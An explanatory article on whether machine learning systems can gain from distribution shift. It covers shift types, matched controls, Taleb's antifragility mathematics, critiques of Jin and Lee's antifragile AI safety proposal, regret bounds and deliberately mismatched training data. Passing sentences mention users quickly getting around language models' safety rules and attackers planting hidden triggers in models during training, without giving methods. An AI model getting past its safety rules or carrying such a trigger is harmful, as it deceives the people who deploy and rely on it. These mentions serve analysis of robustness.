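# Can machine learning systems improve under distribution shift rather than merely tolerate it?

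## What counts as improvement under distribution shift

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, a developer collects pictures, each with the right answer (its label), and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers mostly agree with the labels. Those pictures are the training data. The developer then scores the model on test data, pictures kept out of training, to see whether it has learned anything that applies beyond the training examples.

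A good test score predicts good performance in real use only if the real inputs resemble the test examples in kind and proportion, or, in statistical terms, come from the same probability distribution. Often they don't. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives later. Data unlike the training data is called "out-of-distribution", and systems usually make more mistakes on it. Some researchers, drawing on Nassim Taleb's writing about things that benefit from disorder, think that systems ought to gain from shifts. Judging whether a system does so requires choosing what to compare it with, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

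### Kinds of shift

Here, x is an input, y is its correct answer, and p is how often something occurs. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as p_train ≠ p_test, which does not specify what has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the rule linking inputs to answers, p(y | x), does not. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to sort cartoons of them. In label shift, how common each answer is, p(y), changes, but examples of each class look the same as before. For example, a model that learned to diagnose flu from winter patients might still be in use in July. Flu patients have the same fever and cough as in January, but far fewer of the people with a fever have flu. Concept drift is a change in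 p(y | x). When psychiatrists revise the criteria for a disorder, the same patient with the same symptoms can get a different diagnosis.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds adversarial shift, in which someone picks inputs to make the system err, as spammers do when they reword messages to get past a filter. This category is defined by who causes the change, so it can overlap with the others.

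The kind of shift matters because it affects how much a developer can learn from new data without labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that under covariate shift, a developer can train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, use it to estimate how likely each old input is in the new data relative to the old, and retrain the model with the old examples weighted by that ratio. The method fails when the new data contain inputs that had no chance of appearing in the old data, because the weight is then infinite. Under label shift, the developer measures how often the model mistakes each class for each other class, counts how often it predicts each class on the new data, and solves a set of linear equations for the true class frequencies.

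Concept drift may be undetectable without labels. In the chapter's extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight while the pictures stay the same, so no method could detect the change from unlabelled pictures. Any promise of good performance under shift therefore depends on an assumption about which shifts will occur.

### Why accuracy usually falls

Training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns that hold only in the training data. The same chapter describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from that engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to identify roadsides by that texture.

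Subtler shifts also reduce accuracy. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator to produce realistic pictures at controlled distances from the training pictures. Classifiers lost accuracy steadily as the distance grew, even where people could hardly see a difference. Doubling the number of training pictures made the classifiers basically no more robust. Randomly altering the pictures during training helped, but accuracy still dropped by around 10%.

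Outside the laboratory, the performance loss varies widely. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes substantial losses as routine when a health-record model moves from one institution to another. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that every model scored lower out of distribution on three tabular datasets (credit applications, childhood lead exposure and voting). But the average gap was small, about 0.019 in the worst-affected group of models, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

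Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted real chatbot prompts by date, type of user and place. In each of 192 settings, they compared a language model trained on one set of prompts with another trained on the same number of prompts from the population under test, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the better answer. The model trained on prompts from outside that population lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the prompts differed by type of user. The loss rate could be lower when only the date differed. On prompts from month 7, a model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons and tied 15% against one trained on months 0 to 7. These rates show how often an answer was worse, but not by how much.

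Some shifts do no harm. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for models of tabular data that is meant to raise an alarm only when a shift is likely to cause errors, because simpler detectors also go off when the inputs look different but accuracy is fine. A higher score after a shift therefore doesn't prove that a system has improved. If it scores 80 on its old data and 85 on new data, the new data may simply be easier. We can separate these explanations by comparing two systems on the same dataset, but not by comparing one system's scores on two datasets.

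### Robustness, resilience and antifragility

*Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025), which argues for the antifragile approach, distinguishes three responses to a disturbance. Robustness is keeping performance steady when conditions change. Resilience is returning to the earlier level after a shock, which the paper compares to a rubber band going back to its shape. Antifragility is improving because of shocks or variation. A robust spam filter catches about as much spam as before when spammers change their wording. A resilient one misses a lot for a week and then works as well as it used to. An antifragile one ends up better than it would have been if the spammers had done nothing.

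Engineers in safety-critical industries use "resilience" differently. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), robustness widens the range of conditions in which a component works. Resilience applies outside that range, when the component fails and the rest of the system prevents an accident. This kind of resilience can be excellent even if the component never learns anything. Jin and Lee's definition, a return to the earlier level, is the one relevant to learning.

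By definition, an antifragile system improves because of a shock. That causal link is hard to establish, since many systems improve over time just from more data and training. Crediting an improvement to the shock requires knowing what would have happened without the shock.

### Recovery, net gain and carry-over

The easiest comparison is between an adapting system and a frozen model, meaning the same model left unchanged. If the adapting system does better on shifted data, that is recovery, which can be very useful in practice. But the shift made the frozen model perform worse, so the adapting system may have only undone part of the damage.

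Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GOALPOST*, show that a large recovery can involve little learning. In their simulated task, a pusher moves an object to a goal. A model predicts the outcomes of many candidate actions, and a planner picks the action whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal. In the adapting version, the model also takes a small training step after each stretch of movement to reduce its recent prediction errors. On four object shapes, two of them absent from training, adaptation raised the success rate from 34.1% to 59.5%.

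The planner succeeded more often, but this counts only as recovery. The model does not appear to have learned how the new objects behave, since its one-step prediction error on held-out recordings changed by only −2% to +4%. The researchers also added a single common offset to all the frozen model's predictions at each step, which has the same effect as moving the planner's goal. This recovered 94% of the gain. The weights were also reset to their original values at the start of every episode, so nothing could build up from one episode to the next.

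A system shows net gain if it scores higher on a fixed test than a control that had the same amount of data and compute but was not exposed to the shift. The control needs the same amount of both because a system that adapts has usually seen extra examples and gone through extra training steps, and either can raise its score even without a shift.

Researchers have several ways of ruling out extra data or training as the cause of a gain. *Fretiq* (2026), a small project on recognising which guitar string is sounding, had 2.75 times as much audio in its more varied training condition, so it cut that condition down to the size of the other. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) equalises compute instead, by training the control repeatedly on its original data until it has had as much training as the method under test. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) compared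 further training of a language model on relevant text with further training on the wrong subject. On a task about the purpose of citations in scientific papers, the unadapted model scored 63.0. Further training on computer science papers raised the score to 75.4, and further training on news raised it to 66.4. Roughly 3 of the 12 points could therefore have come from extra training on any text, though the unadapted model's score varied enough between runs that even those 3 may be chance.

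Without such matching, very large reported gains can disappear. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, re-examined two models that detect epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity. An earlier paper had reported that adapting the models to new recordings added 36.2 and 29.5 points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfection 100. In the released code, the adapted models started by default from random weights and the unadapted ones from pretrained weights. When both started from the same weights and used the same sound method for reading out the answers, the gains were −0.6 and +0.01 points. On a second dataset, one model appeared to gain 9.2 points, but adapting it to random noise instead of brain recordings produced a gain of 7.6.

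An unchanged model's scores vary between runs. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained copy of a language model against itself on 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer per problem. It appeared to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. A difference between a system and its control is therefore meaningful only if it exceeds the difference between two runs of the control. Xu and colleagues found that comparing the control with itself once was not enough to estimate this noise reliably.

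Carry-over means doing better than the control on later shifts that are new to both systems. It needs a separate test because a system can do well on one kind of shifted data by learning details specific to that kind. The later data also have to be new to the developer. If the developer tried ten settings and kept the one that did best on the supposedly unseen data, the developer has in effect used those data for training.

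The following example, including its scores, is invented to show how the comparisons fit together. A model identifies animals in pictures from a wildlife camera. Dataset A holds the original daytime pictures, B holds night pictures, and C holds pictures in snow, which are not used to train or adapt any version of the model. The developer makes two copies of the model, then trains one further on A as a control and adapts the other to B, using the same number of pictures and the same amount of compute for each. The original model, kept frozen, does no better than the control on B.

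| | A (original) | B (shifted) | C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, trained further on A | 91 | 61 | 58 |
| System that adapted to B | 88 | 80 | 66 |
| Difference | −3 | +19 | +8 |

The adapted system shows recovery on B and carry-over to C, but no net gain on A, where it is 3 points worse than it could have been with ordinary further training. Which copy to install therefore depends on the mix of pictures expected. If night and snow are equally common, the adapted copy is better by an average of 13.5 points on those pictures and worse by 3 points on daytime ones, so the control is the better choice once more than about 82% of the pictures are daytime ones. C is also only one test of carry-over, and the adapted copy might have done worse than the control on pictures in fog.

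### Chosen and imposed shift

The invented example leaves open why the system received night pictures. A designer may have chosen them for training, or the nights may have grown longer. The scores would look the same in either case but support different conclusions.

A designer who chooses a shift can try several, keep the one that helps, collect labels for it and discard a run that goes wrong. Gururangan and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. On a task of spotting partisan news articles, their unadapted model scored 86.6. Further training on news raised the score to 88.2, while training on computer science papers instead lowered it to 76.4. The test had only 65 articles, so these figures are rough. A designer free to choose would keep the news version and report a small gain.

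A shift imposed by the world does not allow that freedom. It usually comes without labels, and often no one notices when it begins. Such a shift can also be a response to the model's use. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants learn to wear Oxfords, and the pattern no longer predicts repayment. No training data chosen beforehand would have included those applicants, because they changed their shoes in response to the lender's use of the model.

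A gain from well-chosen training data is weak evidence that a system will gain from whatever happens to it after release. Conversely, if a hospital's model does badly at a second hospital, that is no argument against deliberately training on more varied records, which might have prevented the failure.

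## The argument for antifragile systems and how gain is defined

Taleb (2011), in *Antifragility*, coined the word "antifragile" for anything that benefits, on average, from variability. In his example, a fragile parcel is labelled for careful handling, while a sturdy one needs no label because rough handling doesn't affect it. An antifragile parcel would be labelled "please mishandle" because rough handling improves its contents. Machine learning researchers who adopted the word had to define "benefits" for a system that learns, and their definitions differ from Taleb's and from each other.

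### Convex responses

Suppose a system receives an input x and gives a payoff of x². A steady input of 2 gives a payoff of 4 every time. An input that alternates between 1 and 3 has the same average, but its payoffs are 1 and 9, which average 5. If the payoff is √x instead, the steady input does better. Its payoff is about 1.41, while the alternating input's payoffs are 1 and about 1.73, which average about 1.37.

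The function x² is convex, meaning its curve bends upwards, so a step up in x gains more than an equal step down loses. The square root is concave, meaning its curve flattens out, so a step down loses more than an equal step up gains. Jensen's inequality extends this comparison to any spread of inputs around a fixed average. Taleb's example of a concave response is a grandmother's health. She is comfortable for two hours at 70°F but would suffer badly from an hour at 0°F followed by an hour at 140°F, although the average temperature is the same.

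Taleb and West (2023), in *Working with Convex Responses*, compare uneven with even exposure by calculating

[f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)] / 2 − f(x),

where λ is the size of the swing in each direction. For f(x) = x² this equals λ², so a larger swing brings a larger benefit. Their main interest is cancer treatment, where a doctor could replace two equal doses with one of 120% and one of 80%. Whether that helps depends on where the doses fall on the response curve, because the same curve can be convex in one range and concave in another.

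They also point out that any smooth response with a ceiling must become concave as it approaches the ceiling. Accuracy has a ceiling of 100%. Suppose that 1,000 training pictures of snow raise a model's accuracy on snow from 60% to 80%, and another 1,000 raise it only to 85%. Two models with 1,000 pictures each average 80%, whereas one model with none and one with 2,000 average 72.5%. So a system that already performs well is probably in the range where, by Taleb's mathematics, steady conditions give better results than variable ones.

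This kind of benefit involves no learning. A system whose payoff is x² is unchanged after x swings between 1 and 3 a thousand times. A stock option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, doesn't improve at anything either. Volatile prices make it more valuable only because its holder profits from a large rise and loses just the fee after a fall. A convex payoff can therefore be antifragile in Taleb's sense without any net gain.

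A definition based only on averages also gives little information about disasters. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, address this with a central level of outcome, Ω, and a lower danger level, K. They write s⁻ for the average shortfall below Ω, counting outcomes above Ω as zero, and ξ for the part of that shortfall from outcomes below K. Fragility is then ∂ξ/∂s⁻, the rate at which ξ grows as outcomes below Ω spread out. A coffee cup is fragile because it survives thousands of small knocks but breaks from one large one.

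Taleb and Douady prove that, under certain conditions, a response that is concave on the bad side makes a system more fragile. An analyst can therefore look for fragility by checking how a response curves, without knowing how likely a disaster is. In their example, a government expects unemployment of 9% and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If 8% and 10% are equally likely, the expected deficit is 312.5 billion, so ignoring the uncertainty makes the forecast 112.5 billion too low.

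This definition of antifragility has two conditions. Variation must increase the system's payoff over some range of good outcomes, and the system's exposure to bad outcomes must stay below a fixed limit. Trial and error can meet both conditions when each failure does little harm and a success can bring a large benefit. A system that gains from most shocks but collapses under a rare one does not qualify.

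### The case for applying the idea to AI

Jin and Lee argue that AI safety research should adopt this way of thinking for three reasons. First, environments evolve. After developers strengthen a language model's safety rules, users often find a new way around them within days. Second, any model of the world is incomplete, so even an unchanging world can contain events that the designers never considered. Third, they argue that systems decay when nothing challenges them.

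The claim about decay is the weakest. Muscles waste without exercise, but a frozen model's parameters don't change, so its accuracy can fall only if the data change, which the point about evolving environments already covers. A model that keeps training on a narrow objective can lose other abilities or learn to score well in ways its designers didn't want, but the training itself causes that damage. More varied training might prevent it, but that gives little reason to expect benefits from shocks in general.

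Jin and Lee express the claim about incomplete models mathematically, using Markov decision processes, a standard way to describe step-by-step decisions. A Markov decision process consists of the states a system can be in, the actions it can take, the probability P of each next state, and the reward R for each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it earns on average, often with later rewards counting for less.

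They then set two processes side by side. The true process, M, has the real probabilities and rewards. The perceived process, M†, has the same states and actions, but a function w distorts the probabilities and a function u distorts the rewards. Designers choose the policy π† that is best in M†, and the system has to use it in M. If π* is the policy that really is best, the mistake costs

Δ = (value of π* in M) − (value of π† in M).

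Jin and Lee call Δ the robustness gap. In an invented example, a system can send a delivery van over a mountain pass for a reward of 10 or along the main road for a reward of 8. The pass has a 1% chance of a landslide that would reduce the reward by 1,000, so its expected reward is 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0. Designers who treat the landslide as impossible will value the pass at 10 and choose it. The gap is then 8 − 0 = 8.

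### Are catastrophic surprises inevitable?

According to a theorem by Jin and Lee, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a perceived process whose best policy is catastrophically bad in reality. They conclude that such failures, which they call black swan events, are inevitable in sufficiently complex AI systems.

Showing that something "could be constructed" doesn't show that it is "inevitable". Someone could draw a map of any seaside town that would send drivers into the water, but most drivers have a better map. Jin and Lee would have to show that real designers' picture of the world is wrong in this way, and that they fail to correct it in time.

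The theorem is also stronger than the result it adapts. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) states that with three states and two steps, there is some environment in which distorted probabilities change the best policy. Jin and Lee's version changes "some environment" to "any environment" and claims that the resulting policy is catastrophically bad, not just different. This stronger version cannot be right as stated, because in an environment where every action earns the same reward, no policy is worse than any other.

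Jin and Lee also derive a more careful result. Suppose the designers misjudge the value of their chosen policy by at least c and the value of the truly best policy by at most ε, and the chosen policy looks better than the truly best one by at most δ. Then the robustness gap is at least c − (δ + ε). In the van example, c is 10 because the pass seems to be worth 10 but is worth 0. The designers judge the main road correctly, so ε is 0. The pass appears better by 2, so δ is 2. The bound is therefore 8, which equals the actual gap. The result is correct, but it has to assume a large c, which means assuming that the designers have badly misjudged their own choice.

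To support a large c, Jin and Lee cite a lower bound from Lee and colleagues on the error of a distorted valuation. The bound applies however much data the designers collect through the same distorted view. But it holds only under specific conditions, and it shrinks to zero as the designers' perception becomes accurate. Lee and colleagues also assume an environment that never changes, and they propose correcting the perception. In the mountain pass example, a geological survey could do that before any landslide happened.

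Whether people overestimate or underestimate small probabilities also matters. Lee and colleagues define a black swan as an unlikely but possible event that people treat as impossible and whose harm they underestimate. Yet their example of human misjudgement is people who pay 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10. In the paper's own model of how people value losses, that choice makes sense only if the buyers treat the 1% as 1.5% or more. Designers who exaggerated rare dangers in this way would send the van along the main road.

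A more modest argument is that a disaster with the same chance every year becomes almost certain over a long enough period if nobody corrects the system. An event with a 10% chance each year has a 96% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. Jin and Lee make this point about once-in-a-decade events, and it is a good reason not to rely on a single safety test before release.

History also supports the argument for antifragile systems. Security researchers kept discovering attacks that their field had considered impractical. They found tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier, then physical objects that do the same, then hidden triggers that an attacker can plant in a model during training. This record gives us good reason to expect more surprises, but we can't tell from it how many will be catastrophic or whether exposing systems to shocks is the best way to prepare.

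### Caution and recoverable failures

Antifragility seems to require experiments, but in a hospital or a power grid, a single error can do permanent harm. Jin and Lee respond to this objection by proposing to keep the existing safeguards and add stress only within safety limits, in simulations or small trials where a failure is recoverable. They compare this to vaccination and to the small fires that foresters set on purpose. In *Preparing for Black Swans*, Jin (2024) adds that ordinary use may already provide enough disturbance to learn from, so developers may not need to create more.

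Keeping failures recoverable answers the charge of recklessness and fits Taleb and Douady's condition that potential losses must be limited. But developers can only do this if they know beforehand which failures are recoverable. They often know this for familiar hazards, but simulation is little help with unforeseen ones because it contains only what its builders put in. Builders who think landslides are impossible will not simulate them. Small controlled stresses are therefore most useful against hazards that people can already imagine, whereas the argument for antifragility was originally about unforeseen ones.

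Jin and Lee also argue that frequent updates may not be enough, because new weaknesses can appear faster than developers can patch them. They admit that an antifragile system could fail for the same reason, since attackers may adapt faster than developers revise their understanding of the world. They also say that ordinary robustness may be enough in stable, predictable settings.

### Regret in a changing environment

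Jin defines antifragility for a learning system using online learning, the study of systems that act repeatedly and find out the loss from each action only afterwards. In an invented example, the learner is a baker who decides each morning how many loaves to bake and incurs a loss of 1 for every loaf too many or too few. Over four days, customers want 10, 10, 14 and 14 loaves. The baker makes 10 on the first day and then matches the previous day's demand, so the daily losses are 0, 0, 4 and 0.

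Static regret is the baker's total loss minus the loss from baking the best single number every day. Baking 12 every day would lose 8, so the static regret is 4 − 8 = −4, and the baker looks excellent. Dynamic regret is the baker's total loss minus the loss from making the best choice each day. The best daily choices lose nothing, so the dynamic regret is 4. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, calls guarantees on dynamic regret strictly stronger because they compare the learner with choices that can change with the environment.

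Jin's definition also uses a measure V of how much the environment varies. One choice is path length, the total distance that the best action moves from round to round. The baker's best action moves once, from 10 to 14, so V = 4. Jin calls a system order-K antifragile if its dynamic regret equals h(V) whenever the best action stays the same for blocks of K rounds and may move between blocks. The function h must be strictly concave and never negative, with h(V) no larger than V. Antifragility is harder to achieve for smaller K because the best action can move more often. Jin notes that K = 1 would require perfect prediction.

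The baker who copies yesterday's demand isn't antifragile, because antifragility requires the graph of regret against V to flatten out. Each day's loss is the change in demand since the day before, so the regret always equals V and the graph is a straight line.

If h(V) = √V for V of at least 1, the regret is 2 at V = 4 and 4 at V = 16. Four times as much variation doubles the regret, so the regret per unit of variation halves, but the total regret still rises. If V has no upper limit, no function that fits Jin's definition can decrease, because a concave curve that starts to fall must keep falling at least as steeply and would eventually drop below zero. The definition therefore describes harm that grows more and more slowly rather than a benefit from variation.

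Taleb's arithmetic applies to how variation is spread over time in such a system. With h(V) = √V, one year with V = 4 and another with V = 16 give an average regret of 3, while two years with V = 10 give about 3.16. So for the same total variation, the system does better when the variation comes in bursts, though less total variation would lower its regret further.

Regret can also rise while results improve. Suppose a change in the market lets the best possible action earn 10 more, and the learner earns 6 more. The learner is better off, but its regret has grown by 4. Low total regret can also include a disastrous day, since one day that costs 100 adds as much as a hundred days that cost 1 each. Jin acknowledges that Taleb's separate treatment of the downside could help refine the definition.

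### Why unpredictable change defeats every learner

Even this weaker kind of antifragility is impossible when change is unpredictable. Suppose that every K days a coin toss decides whether customers will want only white bread or only brown. The baker must pick one before opening and loses 1 each day the choice is wrong. On the first day after each toss the baker can only guess, so the expected regret over N tosses is at least N/2. If each switch between white and brown adds 1 to V, the expected V is (N − 1)/2. The regret is therefore larger than V on average, whatever the baker's strategy and however large K is.

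The published lower bounds are more general. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) states that sublinear dynamic regret is impossible in general. Regret is sublinear when its total grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that the average per round falls towards zero. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) gives the known lower bound for this kind of problem as √(T(1 + V)), up to a constant factor, where V is path length.

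The floor has both T and V under its square root, so it can grow almost in proportion to V, even though for a fixed T it is concave like Jin's functions. If the best action moves by one unit every four rounds, V is about 25 after 100 rounds and the formula gives about 51. After 400 rounds, V is about 100 and the formula gives about 201, so four times the variation brings nearly four times the regret. Jin makes the same point about the proven guarantees for existing methods, many of which look sublinear only because they assume that the environment changes less and less over time.

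*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) shows how such a lower bound on regret arises. Its learner chooses among options and sees only the payoff of the one it picks. The proof divides the T rounds into blocks of H rounds and starts a new problem in each block. What the learner found out in earlier blocks is then useless, and it incurs regret of at least about √H in each block. Over T/H blocks, the total is at least about T/√H. Shorter blocks increase total regret but require more variation. For a total variation of B, worst-case regret is proportional to B^(1/3) × T^(2/3). If B grows in proportion to T, so does the regret.

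*An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) proves that the ideal version of a guarantee based on the squared steps of the best action, rather than on its path length, is impossible in general. Such a guarantee would be much better for gradual change. If the best action moves by 0.1 in each of 100 rounds, its path length is 10, but the squares of those steps add up to only 1.

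Jin accepts these results but questions their assumption that the environment changes in the least helpful way possible, since changes in the world often have structure. V measures how much the environment changes, but a learner is hurt only by the part of the change it can't predict. If customers wanted white bread on weekdays and brown at weekends, V would keep growing every week, but a baker who had noticed the pattern would stop losing anything.

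Jin suggests several kinds of structure that might help. Hidden states, such as the season or the phase of an epidemic, may make apparently random changes predictable. Physical systems often change smoothly, or settle down after a disturbance. A learner may also receive some feedback after a change and have time to adjust before anyone scores it. Some solutions lie outside the algorithm, such as taking sensor readings more often.

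Jin warns, though, that assuming smoothness or predictability could rule out the surprises that motivated the project. A method that learns seasonal patterns may achieve very low regret for years and still handle a flood no better than before.

### A gap that shrinks over time

Jin and Lee use a different definition, which drops the requirement of a concave response to variation. They describe two loops. In the inner loop, developers improve a system's policy under their current picture of the world. In the outer loop, new attacks or other evidence lead them to revise that picture. After each revision t there is an average robustness gap, Δ(t), and Jin and Lee average these gaps over all T revisions so far:

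R(T) = [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)] / T.

A system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if R(T) rises. This definition is closer to the everyday idea of getting better. But the formula has no term for a shock, and Jin and Lee explicitly allow the true environment to stay the same throughout.

An ordinary learner in a fixed environment therefore passes just by learning from experience. *Online Learning* explains that when the best action never changes, a learner can achieve sublinear regret, so its average regret tends towards zero. Other systems that few people would call antifragile also pass, as these invented numbers show.

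| System | Gap after revisions 1 to 4 | Average gap so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, nothing changes | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 4.7, 3.8 |
| One repair, then no further work | 8, 1, 1, 1 | 8, 4.5, 3.3, 2.8 |
| Early progress, now getting worse | 8, 2, 2, 3 | 8, 5, 4, 3.8 |

The middle row is awkward for Jin and Lee because the average keeps falling even though the developers fix one problem and then leave the system alone, which is the attitude their paper criticises. The average falls because the bad first result counts for less and less. In the bottom row, it still falls even though the latest gap has grown from 2 to 3.

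The definition can also label a system fragile even though it benefits from shocks. Suppose attackers are improving quickly, and a system's gap grows from 8 to 9 when it trains on their attacks but would have grown to 12 without that training. The training helped, but the system counts as fragile because its average gap rose. To capture this benefit, the definition would need a comparison with a control that was not exposed to the shocks, as in a test of net gain or carry-over.

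The gap is also hard to calculate in practice, because it depends on the value of the best policy in the true environment, which nobody knows if the environment contains unknown dangers. Jin and Lee suggest comparing a system with the best model that people can feasibly build, and using detailed simulations to estimate the gap. A falling estimate would then show progress on the dangers in those models. They describe designing methods that reliably shrink the gap as an open problem.

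### Two measures applied to real systems

Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, looked for antifragility in image classifiers. They set some of a network's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to zero and measured how its accuracy changed. They did this at many thresholds, on ordinary images and on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. They tested four network designs on three standard image datasets.

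The score sums the differences between actual and expected accuracy over all thresholds. Expected accuracy is assumed to fall in proportion to the share of parameters removed, so a network that loses 30% of a layer is expected to keep 70% of its original accuracy. The parameters count as antifragile if the total is clearly positive.

A network that kept 90% of its original accuracy after losing 30% of a layer would therefore contribute to a positive score, even though the removal made it worse. Engineers have long known that they can delete many parameters from a large network with little loss of accuracy, so a positive score may just reflect redundancy. Taleb would call a system that survives because of redundancy "robust". Pravin and colleagues did occasionally see accuracy rise after a removal, which is a benefit in the ordinary sense, but their score can be positive without any such rise.

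They also used the scores to choose which parameters to retrain. When they retrained only those classed as robust or antifragile, two of the network families became more accurate on the altered images. That improvement came from the selective retraining. It doesn't show that the networks gained from losing parameters, since they learned nothing during the removal test.

*When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) proposes CAFE, a measure for language models. The researchers built five systems to assess a bank's financial risks. The simplest made a single call to a language model. The others combined several calls: a team of specialists, a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, a debate with a supervising controller, and a group of independent analysts with another call to merge their answers. The researchers wrote 50 clean prompts and made ten harder versions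 of each by adding contradictions, extra detail, ambiguous references and out-of-date figures.

An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 on four qualities, including coherence and the handling of contradictions. The harder prompts lowered the average score of all five systems by 32% to 35%, so all five were fragile by any ordinary standard. The single call dropped from 0.83 to 0.57, and the group of analysts from 0.84 to 0.54.

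CAFE instead compares how widely stress varies across the prompts with how widely it appears to vary when estimated from the judge's scores. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the scores from the amount of each kind of stress in a prompt, then ran it backwards to estimate how much stress would explain the scores each answer received. The spread in the prompts was about 0.19, and the estimated spread ranged from 0.26 to 0.28. The researchers call the difference a Jensen gap and regard a positive one as "antifragility-compatible", meaning that the stress has produced varied responses from which a later system might learn.

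All five gaps were clearly positive. The merged group of analysts had both the largest gap and the largest loss of quality. De la Chica and colleagues acknowledge that none of the systems improved under stress, and that CAFE only shows where it may be worth trying to make a system learn.

It may not show even that. A wide spread of estimates could mean that a system reacts to different stresses in distinct and informative ways, or it could come from noise. The fitted formula explained less than half of the variation in the judge's scores on average, and when the researchers used it in reverse to estimate stress from the scores, some of the unexplained variation may have appeared as differences in stress. Their confidence intervals account for the limited number of prompts but not for this problem. Running the same prompts several times would help separate the two explanations by showing how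 much the estimates vary when the stress stays the same.

As a next step, the researchers propose connecting the measure to a system that adapts and testing whether quality rises with repeated use. For example, contradictory prompts could go to the debating pair and out-of-date figures to a checker. To show net gain, they would also need a control that had adapted for just as long on clean prompts.

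## Training on a different distribution on purpose

Taleb's and Jin's definitions concern variation that happens to a system. A developer can also create a shift deliberately, by training a model on data that don't match the data it will be used on. Training on a mismatched distribution sometimes gives better results on the target than training on a matched one. Researchers call this positive distribution shift. The improvement is a net gain if both models had the same amount of data and compute.

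### An exam with two topics

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, imagine a student with 100 hours to prepare for a history exam. European history makes up 90% of the exam and Chinese history 10%. The topics are equally difficult, and after n hours on either one, the student gets a fraction 1/n of its questions wrong. Dividing the hours in the same proportions as the exam gives an error rate of

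0.9 × 1/90 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.010 + 0.010 = 2.0%.

Spending 75 hours on European history and 25 on Chinese history gives

0.9 × 1/75 + 0.1 × 1/25 = 0.012 + 0.004 = 1.6%.

The second plan is better because each extra hour on a topic helps less than the one before. If a topic makes up a share p of the exam and the student has already spent n hours on it, another hour lowers the exam error by about p/n². After 90 hours of European history, that is 0.011 percentage points. After 10 hours of Chinese history, it is 0.1 points, nine times as much. The student should move hours to Chinese history until an extra hour lowers the error equally on both topics, which happens when p₁/n₁² = p₂/n₂². The best number of hours for each topic is therefore proportional to the square root of its exam share. The square root of 0.9 is three times the square root of 0.1, so the best split is 75 to 25.

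With N hours of study in total, the matched plan has an error of 2/N and the best plan has an error of 1.6/N, so the best plan needs 20% less study time to reach any given error. Doubling the hours halves the error under both plans, so the shift improves the constant but not the rate at which error falls.

The same reasoning applies when the error on a topic is A/n^α, where A reflects how hard the topic is and α how quickly practice helps. If α is the same for every topic, the best share of time is proportional to (pA)^(1/(α+1)). With α = 1/2 and equally hard topics, the best split for the history exam is about 81 to 19, which lowers the error only from 12.65% to 12.29%. If α differs between topics, the slowest topics take up an increasing share of the time as the budget grows, because the errors on the others have almost disappeared.

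Medvedev and Lyu's team also prove that with three or more unrelated topics, some practice mix that differs from the exam works better than one that matches it, for almost every possible exam, unless practice has no effect. The benefit may be small, and an exam divided equally between equally hard topics is an exception. When topics differ in difficulty, unequal practice can work better even for an equally divided exam. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), the target was an equal mix of several kinds of text, and language models trained on a calculated unequal mix predicted new text better than models trained on the equal one. Training on one kind of text usually helps with others too, so the square-root rule is probably only part of the explanation.

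Training on a different distribution can make error fall faster as data grows when the task is to memorise separate facts. Suppose a learner knows a fact after seeing it once, and the k-th most common fact appears with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5. A million examples drawn at those frequencies mostly repeat the common facts and include only about 14,000 different ones. A more even training set of the same size could include hundreds of thousands. If there are at least about as many facts as examples, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues prove that the best training mix makes the error fall in proportion to 1/N^(1/2), where N is the number of examples, instead of the 1/N^(1/3) that comes from training at the original frequencies. Using 100 times as many examples then divides the error by 10 instead of 4.6.

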